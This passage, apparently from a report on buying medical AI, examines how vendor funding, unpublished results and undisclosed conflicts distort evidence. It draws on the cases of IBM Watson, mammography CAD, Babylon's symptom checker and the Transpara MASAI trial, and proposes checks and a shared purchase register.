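How a study determines whether a bone is broken can greatly change its results. When experts decide from an X-ray, a fracture that doesn't show on the X-ray never counts as a miss. CT scans reveal more of these fractures. All six vendor-funded studies that Husarek and colleagues reviewed relied on X-rays. The two studies that used CT had no vendor funding and reported sensitivities of only 42% and 72%.

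Nine of the 11 unfunded studies also relied on X-rays, so we can't conclude that vendors chose the easier standard on purpose. The 42% also came from software for chest X-rays, on which people often miss broken ribs too. The harder standard in two unfunded studies may explain part of the difference in average sensitivity between funded and unfunded studies.

Developers may also get better results because they are skilled users. *Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis of Superficial Mycoses*, a review of tools for diagnosing fungal infections, points out that a test run by a tool's developers measures how it performs when experts use it. Errors that skilled use prevented return when ordinary staff use the tool, even though the developers reported their results honestly.

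### What goes unpublished

*Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care* (Maru, Kuwatsuru and colleagues, 2025) followed 316 registered AI studies that ended before 2021. Three years after completion, 79% had no results in a journal or on the US trial registry. A vendor's published papers could therefore be the most favorable of a much larger number of studies.

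Companies were not clearly worse than universities or hospitals at publishing their results. Among the 842 completed studies in the sample, some of them recent, industry sponsors had published 13.7% of their studies in journals within three years, compared with 15.1% for universities and 12.4% for hospitals. The search relied mainly on registration numbers, so it missed papers that didn't give one. It also could not show whether the unpublished results were worse than the published ones, or count tests that a company never registered.

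### The case for vendor-funded research

Vendors can reply that much of this research would not exist without their money. According to *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), private sources provided two-thirds of US health research funding in 2005. But researchers outside industry may receive little of this private money. In Canada, industry spent C$26.4 billion on research in natural sciences and engineering in 2024, and C$25.1 billion of that stayed within industry.

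A financial tie doesn't make a result false. Epic's figures for its second sepsis model held up well in four health systems. People without ties to the vendor can have their own reasons to favour one result. A hospital that has spent a year installing a product wants it to work, and a researcher may get more attention for showing that a famous product fails.

Four safeguards would let a buyer check a vendor-funded study instead of relying on the sponsor's good faith:

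- **A registered plan.** If researchers publish their main measure before they collect data, readers can see whether they later changed it.
- **Independent analysis.** In *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot*, which tested a chatbot for people with Parkinson's disease, one author owned the company that built it. Two authors with no ties to that company or to the foundation that commissioned the chatbot judged which conversations were failures.
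- **Data access.** Other researchers can then try a stricter definition of a true case or a different threshold.
- **Freedom to publish.** The contract should let the researchers publish whatever they find. The vendor can have 30 days to comment, but no veto.

There is little evidence that these safeguards make results less favourable to sponsors. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-funded trials, mostly unrelated to AI. Results favoured the sponsor in 90% of trials with a publicly available protocol and 84% of those without one, a difference that could be due to chance. Only five of the 409 had made their data available to others. The safeguards are still worth asking for, because without them a buyer cannot find out whether a favourable result depended on the sponsor's choices.

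### Looking up undisclosed ties

A buyer can start with the authors' affiliations and the statements on funding and competing interests, then search for American authors in the free Open Payments database. *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* reports such a check on presenters at a surgical meeting in 2023 and 2024. Of 683 authors, 82 (12%) had significant potential conflicts that they had not disclosed.

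A search of the database can miss an author's ties. Bergman and colleagues found only 95 of 390 AI device makers in it, and they believe this is mainly because the others had made no reportable payments. Companies that sell only software outside device law generally don't have to report, and the database would not show a hospital's shares in a vendor. So the buyer should also ask the vendor to list every payment, discount and share it has given to the authors and reference hospitals. If the contract includes that list as a warranty, a false answer is a breach.

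### Sorting a vendor's eight papers

Suppose the maker of the infection alert sends a hospital eight supporting papers. The maker now sells version 3, and the hospital wants to know how many infections that version misses on adult wards and whether patients get treated sooner.

| Paper | Ties to the vendor | Version | What it measured | Does it bear on the purchase? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employees wrote it | 1 | AUROC on the development data | No, old version |
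| 2 | Employees wrote it | 2 | AUROC at three hospitals | No, old version |
| 3 | Authors' university earns licence income | 1 | Deaths before and after installation | No, old version |
| 4 | None found | Prototype | Sensitivity at one hospital | No, never on sale |
| 5 | Authors are paid consultants | 3 | Time saved on paperwork | No, wrong outcome |
| 6 | None found | 3 | Whether nurses liked the screen | No, wrong outcome |
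| 7 | None found | 3 | Missed infections and false alerts on adult wards at six hospitals | Yes |
| 8 | Vendor grant, but a university held and analysed the data | 3 | Time to antibiotics on adult wards, in a randomised trial | Yes |

The hospital may have to ask the vendor which version each paper tested, because only 27% of the eye-imaging studies in Ong and colleagues' sample reported it. If the vendor can show that version 3 changed only the screen design, paper 2 becomes relevant again.

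Three of the papers have no known financial ties. A hospital that kept only those would have a prototype study, a survey of nurses and paper 7, and would lose the only randomised trial. It is better to sort the papers by version and outcome first, then use the ties to decide how closely to check those that remain. For paper 8, the hospital should look up the registered plan and confirm that time to antibiotics was the original main measure. Neither paper 7 nor paper 8 shows whether fewer patients die.

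The hospital should also check that papers 7 and 8 describe different patients. In the fracture review, two studies of the same product each list 300 patients, and their figures for sex, age and number of fractures are identical, so they probably used the same patients. Husarek and colleagues classed one study as funded and the other as unfunded.

### Measuring the size of the effect

The reviews of fracture and eye products are far too small to measure an effect like the one in the Cochrane review. If half of independent studies favoured the product and sponsored ones did so 1.27 times as often, researchers would need about 200 studies of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Radiology already has enough studies. Antonissen and colleagues collected 639 papers on 173 products and judged a little under half of the papers to be independent. Reviewers could rate how favourable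 each paper's results are without seeing its authors or funding.

That comparison would still mix the effect of funding with differences in products and patients. An experiment could separate them. For each of 30 products, the vendor would choose and pay one team, and a group of hospitals would choose and pay another. Both teams would test the same version on records from the same hospitals, but each would first register a plan with its own choice of patients, threshold and definition of a true case. A third team would then test every product under both plans. The difference between the third team's two sets of results would measure how much the choice of plan matters. Any difference between its results and another team's published figures for the same plan would measure the effect of analysis and reporting.

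## Could better checks have prevented earlier purchasing failures?

People who favour strict checks before purchase say that earlier failures gave plenty of warning, such as a study that tested a different version of the product or a vendor that could not say where its test patients came from. If they are right, a hospital can avoid most bad purchases with a few days of questions. Others reply that these signs are obvious only in hindsight, and that the real faults appear when busy staff use a product on thousands of patients. A hospital that agrees with them should spend less on checks beforehand and more on monitoring the product and negotiating the right to leave the contract.

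Three products have public records long enough for a rough test of what a careful buyer could have known when signing the contract: IBM's Watson, software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays), and Babylon's symptom checker.

### IBM Watson at MD Anderson

MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston hired IBM to adapt Watson, a question-answering computer that had won a television quiz in 2011, to help doctors choose cancer treatments. The new system did not exist yet, so the hospital had no study, clearance or test result to review. It could rely only on IBM's reputation and the judgement of Lynda Chin, the senior scientist who led the project.

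MD Anderson spent $62.1 million on the project before abandoning it. The Cancer Letter's *Audit* (2017) reports that auditors found the hospital had skirted the University of Texas System's procurement rules. Chin had set up agreements with IBM and with the consultancy PwC, which was to write a business plan. Most of these agreements were not competitively bid, according to MacSurfer. Databahn's *MD Anderson IBM Watson* quotes further findings that the project bypassed the hospital's usual IT approval process and that the hospital paid the contractors' invoices in full.

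IBM responded that the project had been a success and that MD Anderson could probably have put the system into use. The audit doesn't show whether IBM was right, because the auditors examined the purchasing and not the quality of Watson's advice. But the audit is good evidence that ordinary controls would have limited the loss. Competitive bidding would have required someone to write down what the system had to do. If the hospital had then split the money into six equal payments and stopped after the second because IBM had missed its targets, it would have lost about $21 million.

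### Watson for Oncology and agreement with doctors

IBM also sold a finished product, Watson for Oncology, which it trained with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. IBM said that 230 hospitals worldwide used it and that its recommendations drew on data from real patients, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018).

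In July 2018, STAT reported on internal IBM slides that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". According to Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds*, the slides attributed these to training on a few hypothetical patients and the opinions of a few specialists. Healthcare Dive reported that an IBM executive had presented the slides in June and July 2017, so IBM knew of the complaints about a year before the public did. One complaint came from a doctor at Jupiter Hospital in Florida, who told IBM that the hospital had bought the product for marketing and could not use it for most cases.

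IBM called STAT's account "not an accurate or timely representation", and Fortune (2018) noted that no patients had come to harm. Even so, a buyer could have asked how many real patients' records IBM had used for each cancer. Asking is free, but it helps only if the vendor answers truthfully, which is a reason to put the answer in the contract.

The published studies would not have exposed the fault, because they mostly measured whether Watson agreed with doctors. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine such studies covering 2,463 patients. Agreement varied widely. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* gives breast cancer figures of 93% in an Indian study, 79% in a Chinese one and 76% in a Thai one. A later Thai study found 56% agreement for cervical cancer. The main reason for disagreement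 in China was the cost of treatment, which has little to do with whether the advice was medically sound.

Suppose Watson agrees with the doctors about 810 of 1,000 patients. Watson changes nothing for those patients, so any benefit or harm comes from the other 190. The agreement rate doesn't show whether Watson or the doctors were right about those 190.

The definition of agreement was also generous. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* reports 66.9% agreement for 175 patients. In a third of the matching cases, Watson had listed the doctors' choice only "for consideration". In another 35 cases, Watson had marked the doctors' choice "not recommended". Agreement was 87.5% for stage I cancers and 47.1% for stage IV. Patients whose doctors agreed with Watson would therefore tend to live longer even if its advice made no difference.

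IBM staff co-wrote some of this research, including the Thai study *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021). But independent studies that measured agreement had the same problem.

A hospital could have learned more by having two oncologists review Watson's advice for 100 of its past patients and mark anything dangerous. The advice would have been mixed with the real treatment decisions so that the oncologists didn't know which was which. At 20 minutes per patient, reviewing Watson's advice alone would have taken them about 67 hours in total. If one recommendation in 20 was dangerous, they would have had a 99% chance of seeing at least one.

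### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks places on a mammogram for the radiologist to look at again. Its makers claimed that radiologists would then miss fewer cancers. The FDA approved the first product in 1998 through premarket approval, its strictest route, after promising results on stored mammograms. Medicare and many private insurers paid for it, and radiologists came to use it on almost three-quarters of American screening mammograms, according to NEJM Clinician.

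A clinic that bought CAD in 2000 could point to a strict regulator and published studies, but not to a large study of ordinary practice. The first came in 2007, when a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, analysed mammograms from 43 facilities in three states. AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* describes the reaction. Two larger studies followed Fenton's.

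| Published | Mammograms | Facilities | Findings with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 429,345 | 43; seven started using CAD | Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, biopsies rose by about 20%, and sensitivity did not rise significantly |
| 2011 | 1.6 million | 90; 25 used CAD | Recalls for more tests rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, and sensitivity did not change |
| 2015 | 625,625 | 66 | No measure of accuracy improved |

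Fenton's team estimated that for each extra cancer found with CAD, clinics would recall about 157 women and perform biopsies on 15. They estimated that using CAD nationwide would cost an extra $550 million a year. One team member owned shares in the company that made the software and was paid to advise it, so a buyer who ignored every study with financial ties to a vendor would have missed this warning.

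The 2007 study included only 156 women with cancer whose mammograms were read with CAD, too few to rule out a useful gain in sensitivity. The maker had also updated its software since 2002, so the results might not have applied to the product then on sale. The 2015 study made it much harder to defend CAD on these grounds. It covered digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists, according to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute's *Computer-aided detection does not improve breast cancer screening* (2015). Radiologists who worked both with and without CAD found a smaller share of cancers when they used it. Fenton then urged Medicare to stop paying for CAD, in a commentary that The Hospitalist's *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD* summarises.

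*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a trial with 31,057 women, is the best evidence in CAD's favour. One reader with CAD found 87.2% of the cancers and two readers without it found 87.7%, but the single reader with CAD recalled slightly more women. The trial had no group in which a single reader worked without CAD, so it could not show how much CAD added. It suggests that the software could do better in a well-run national programme than in the average American clinic.

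Stored mammograms were a poor guide to how the software would perform in ordinary screening because many of them showed cancer. In ordinary screening, about five women in 1,000 have cancer, and radiologists saw nearly 2,000 false marks for each correct one. Radiologists could respond by recalling more women or by learning to ignore the marks, and a company that tested the software alone would not observe either response.

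A single clinic could have noticed a rise in recalls as large as the one in the 2007 study, from 10.1% to 13.2%. Comparing 1,700 mammograms from before installation with 1,700 from afterwards would have given it an 80% chance of detecting the change. At about 250 mammograms a month, the average for the seven facilities, collecting the second 1,700 would have taken seven months. But detecting the smaller rise in the 2011 study would have required about 50,000 mammograms from before installation and another 50,000 from afterwards. Fenton's team thought researchers would need about 750,000 in total to measure the effect on sensitivity.

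### Babylon's exam score

Babylon, a London company, offered a chatbot that asked people about their symptoms, suggested causes and told them whether to call an ambulance, see a doctor or look after themselves. In June 2018, the company announced that its AI had scored 81% on diagnostic questions like those in the final exam for British general practitioners (GPs), which had an average pass mark of 72%. It described the AI's health advice as "on-par with practising clinicians", according to Scientific Computing World's *Babylon AI achieves equivalent accuracy with human doctors*.

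A careful reader could have found several reasons for doubt in the company's own paper. In *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors*, Razzaki, Baker and colleagues (2018) report 13 correct answers out of 15 on one set of exam questions and 27 out of 36 on another. The average of the two percentages is 81%, but the combined score is 40 out of 51, or 78%. The 95% interval for that score is about 65% to 87%, so the AI might have scored below 72% on a longer test. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the AI's top three suggestions. They also warn that the result does not show an ability to pass the whole exam. In the later journal version, *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*, the section on public test cases covered 30 cases from an earlier study and no exam questions.

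In the main experiment, GPs acted out 100 invented cases for the chatbot and for seven other GPs. Some of the GPs playing patients worked for Babylon. Every case involved a condition that the chatbot covered, so none involved pregnancy, skin problems or children. The chatbot listed the right condition in 80.0% of cases, and the doctors did so in 83.9% on average. An independent judge considered the chatbot's advice on urgency safe in 97.0% of cases, compared with 93.1% for the doctors. Three unsafe answers in 100 cases are compatible with a true rate of unsafe advice as high as 8.5%.

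Babylon also advertised 98% accuracy on common conditions, compared with 52% to 99% for doctors. These figures gave more weight to cases of common illnesses. The doctor who scored 52% had scored 81% before the weighting, and the drop was mainly due to one missed case of a very common condition.

The paper states that Babylon had not yet released the tested version, and that the paper is "not designed to be relied upon for any other purpose" than information and academic discussion. A buyer who read the footnotes would have known that the study didn't cover the product on sale.

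In November 2018, outside researchers Fraser, Coiera and Wong wrote in *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers* that the study offered no convincing evidence that the system could outperform doctors in any realistic situation, and that it might do significantly worse. They pointed out that doctors, not patients, had entered the symptoms. Postelnicu reports in *Researchers question Babylon claims that its system beat doctors at RCGP exam* that Babylon called publishing the study an "unprecedented step" and replied that the chatbot had matched doctors on specific cases under test conditions. This claim about matching doctors was much narrower than the one Babylon had made in June.

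An earlier warning came in 2017, when Fraser and Wong helped *Wired UK* compare symptom checkers and Babylon's did worst at identifying common illnesses, according to Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot*. In NHS England's own pilot of four symptom checkers, agreement with clinical experts had ranged from 30% to 95%, according to *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, so buyers had reason to expect large differences between products.

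The NHS still bought Babylon's services, and by 2019 the company ran the fifth-largest general practice in England. *Babylon Health*, a page from the campaign group NHS For Sale, cites a report in *The Times* that Babylon received at least £22 million from the NHS over three years. That sum covers all its services, including video appointments with human doctors. Some of the purchases came before the exam claim, so the score cannot explain them.

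Doctors then found that Babylon's chatbot gave dangerous answers. Undark describes a test in which a 59-year-old smoker reported sudden chest pain and nausea. The chatbot raised the possibility of heart trouble and advised emergency care if the user was male, but suggested depression or a panic attack if the user was female. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Regulator reveals ‘concerns’ over Babylon’s ‘chatbot’*, the UK's device regulator admitted to concerns in a letter to David Watkins, a cancer specialist who had documented such faults for years.

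Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health exits last NHS hospital contract as a ‘distraction’* reports that Babylon called Watkins a "troll" and said only 100 of the doctor's 2,400 tests had raised any concern. Watkins was looking for faults, so 4% isn't an estimate of the error rate for ordinary users. But a low rate is a poor defence when some of the errors concern heart attacks. Neither these tests nor Babylon's later collapse as a business shows how many patients were harmed.

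### Which checks would have worked

The costs below are rough estimates. They leave out the time needed to organise each check.

| Purchase | What buyers had to rely on | Check that would probably have caught the fault | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson at MD Anderson | None of the six; IBM's reputation | Contract terms: competitive bids and payment by results | A few weeks of staff time |
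| Watson for Oncology | Vendor disclosure and published studies of agreement | Testing on site: a blind review of advice for 100 past patients | About 67 hours of oncologists' time |
| CAD | Device regulator and published studies of stored mammograms | Shared testing in ordinary practice | Data on about 750,000 mammograms |
| Babylon's symptom checker | A company's published study | Shared testing, with members of the public entering the symptoms | About 150 hours for three people to enter 200 cases each, plus doctors' time to mark the answers |

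Watson and Babylon support the view that warning signs were visible before purchase. CAD better supports the opposite view, because no clinic could have measured its effect on missed cancers in advance. But a buyer could still have seen that nobody had tested CAD on a large scale in ordinary practice. Medicare could have started by paying for it only in clinics that reported their results. Such a large study would have been expensive, but probably far cheaper than years of national use at $550 million a year.

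More checks would not have helped every buyer. MD Anderson already had rules on procurement and IT approval, and the project bypassed them. If Jupiter Hospital bought Watson for marketing, a poor result on 100 patients might not have stopped the purchase. A check prevents a bad purchase only if someone has the authority to refuse the product and a reason to do so.

### A breast-screening product that did well

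One objection is that these cases, like Epic's first sepsis model and the claims by Pieces and Evolv, are well known because they failed. If successful products had the same warning signs when hospitals bought them, the signs can't help buyers tell good products from bad ones. The fairest comparison for CAD is a newer AI product for the same task.

Transpara gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marks suspicious areas. In the AI group of the Swedish MASAI trial, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. The trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to the two groups between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

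Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports no significant rise in false positives. The trial's final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), covers interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds and often mean that screening missed something. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without (HealthDay, 2026). This is good evidence that AI did not lead to more missed cancers. ecancer goes too far in reporting that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%, because the difference is about 11 women and could be due to chance.

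Transpara passes most of the checks that the other products failed. The trial took place in ordinary screening, measured an outcome close to what patients care about and compared the product with a realistic alternative. Swedish public and charitable funders paid for the trial. A buyer should still read the declarations of interest, because one author, Gommers, works at Radboud University Medical Centre, where the company behind Transpara began.

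The version check is less reassuring. MASAI used version 1.7, while *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* tested both that version and version 2.1. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7, but did no better on interval cancers. It is probably at least as good, but the trial did not test it. The setting matters too, because an American clinic with one reader per mammogram has no second reader to drop and so cannot cut its reading by 44% that way.

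Rival vendors also can't cite this result as evidence for their own products. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* found a higher detection rate with another product in Germany, but radiologists there chose when to use the AI, so the evidence is weaker. Euronews' *Can AI help detect breast cancer faster?* (2026) reports that another large trial is planned.

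The hindsight objection is partly right. In early 2021, Transpara lacked a large trial in ordinary practice, as CAD had in 1998. A rule against buying any product without such a trial would have stopped both, sparing American women unnecessary biopsies but delaying some Swedish women's diagnoses. The Swedish programme used Transpara within a trial, so it did not have to choose between rejecting the product and adopting it outright. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the first safety analysis, of 80,033 women, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. That was enough to show that detection had not fallen, so the trial could continue. The lack of earlier trials was therefore a good reason to limit how each product was used, but not to reject it.

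The evidence for Watson and Babylon had faults that the evidence for MASAI did not. If a vendor misdescribes its training data or advertises a score from an unreleased version, a buyer has grounds to refuse the product until the vendor corrects the claim. But one successful product, MASAI, is far too few to show how often good vendors make claims like these.

### Records that would settle the question

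Hospitals could find out which warning signs matter by recording every purchase in a shared register, including the ones that go well. On the day it signs a contract, each hospital would enter the product and version, the vendor's claims, the evidence it saw, the checks it ran, their results and cost, and what it expected the product to achieve. Nobody could change these entries later, so hindsight could not affect them.

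After one year and after three, the hospital would report whether it still used the product, how accurate it had been, and any serious incidents. Outside assessors who had not seen the first set of entries would decide whether the purchase had failed, using a definition set in advance. Otherwise a hospital might call a product a success because it had paid for it.

The register would need relatively few purchases to test whether a warning sign predicts failure. If 30% of purchases with the sign failed, compared with 15% of those without it, about 120 purchases of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A few hundred hospitals could supply that many within a year or two, though rarer signs would take longer.

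Hospitals should also record the products they reject. If one hospital turns down an infection alert and another buys it, the second hospital's experience helps show whether the first was right to refuse. Careful hospitals may be better at noticing failures, which would make their checks look useless or even harmful. The register could address this by choosing at random which purchases get an extra check, such as a blind review of 100 past patients, and comparing how often purchases fail with and without it.
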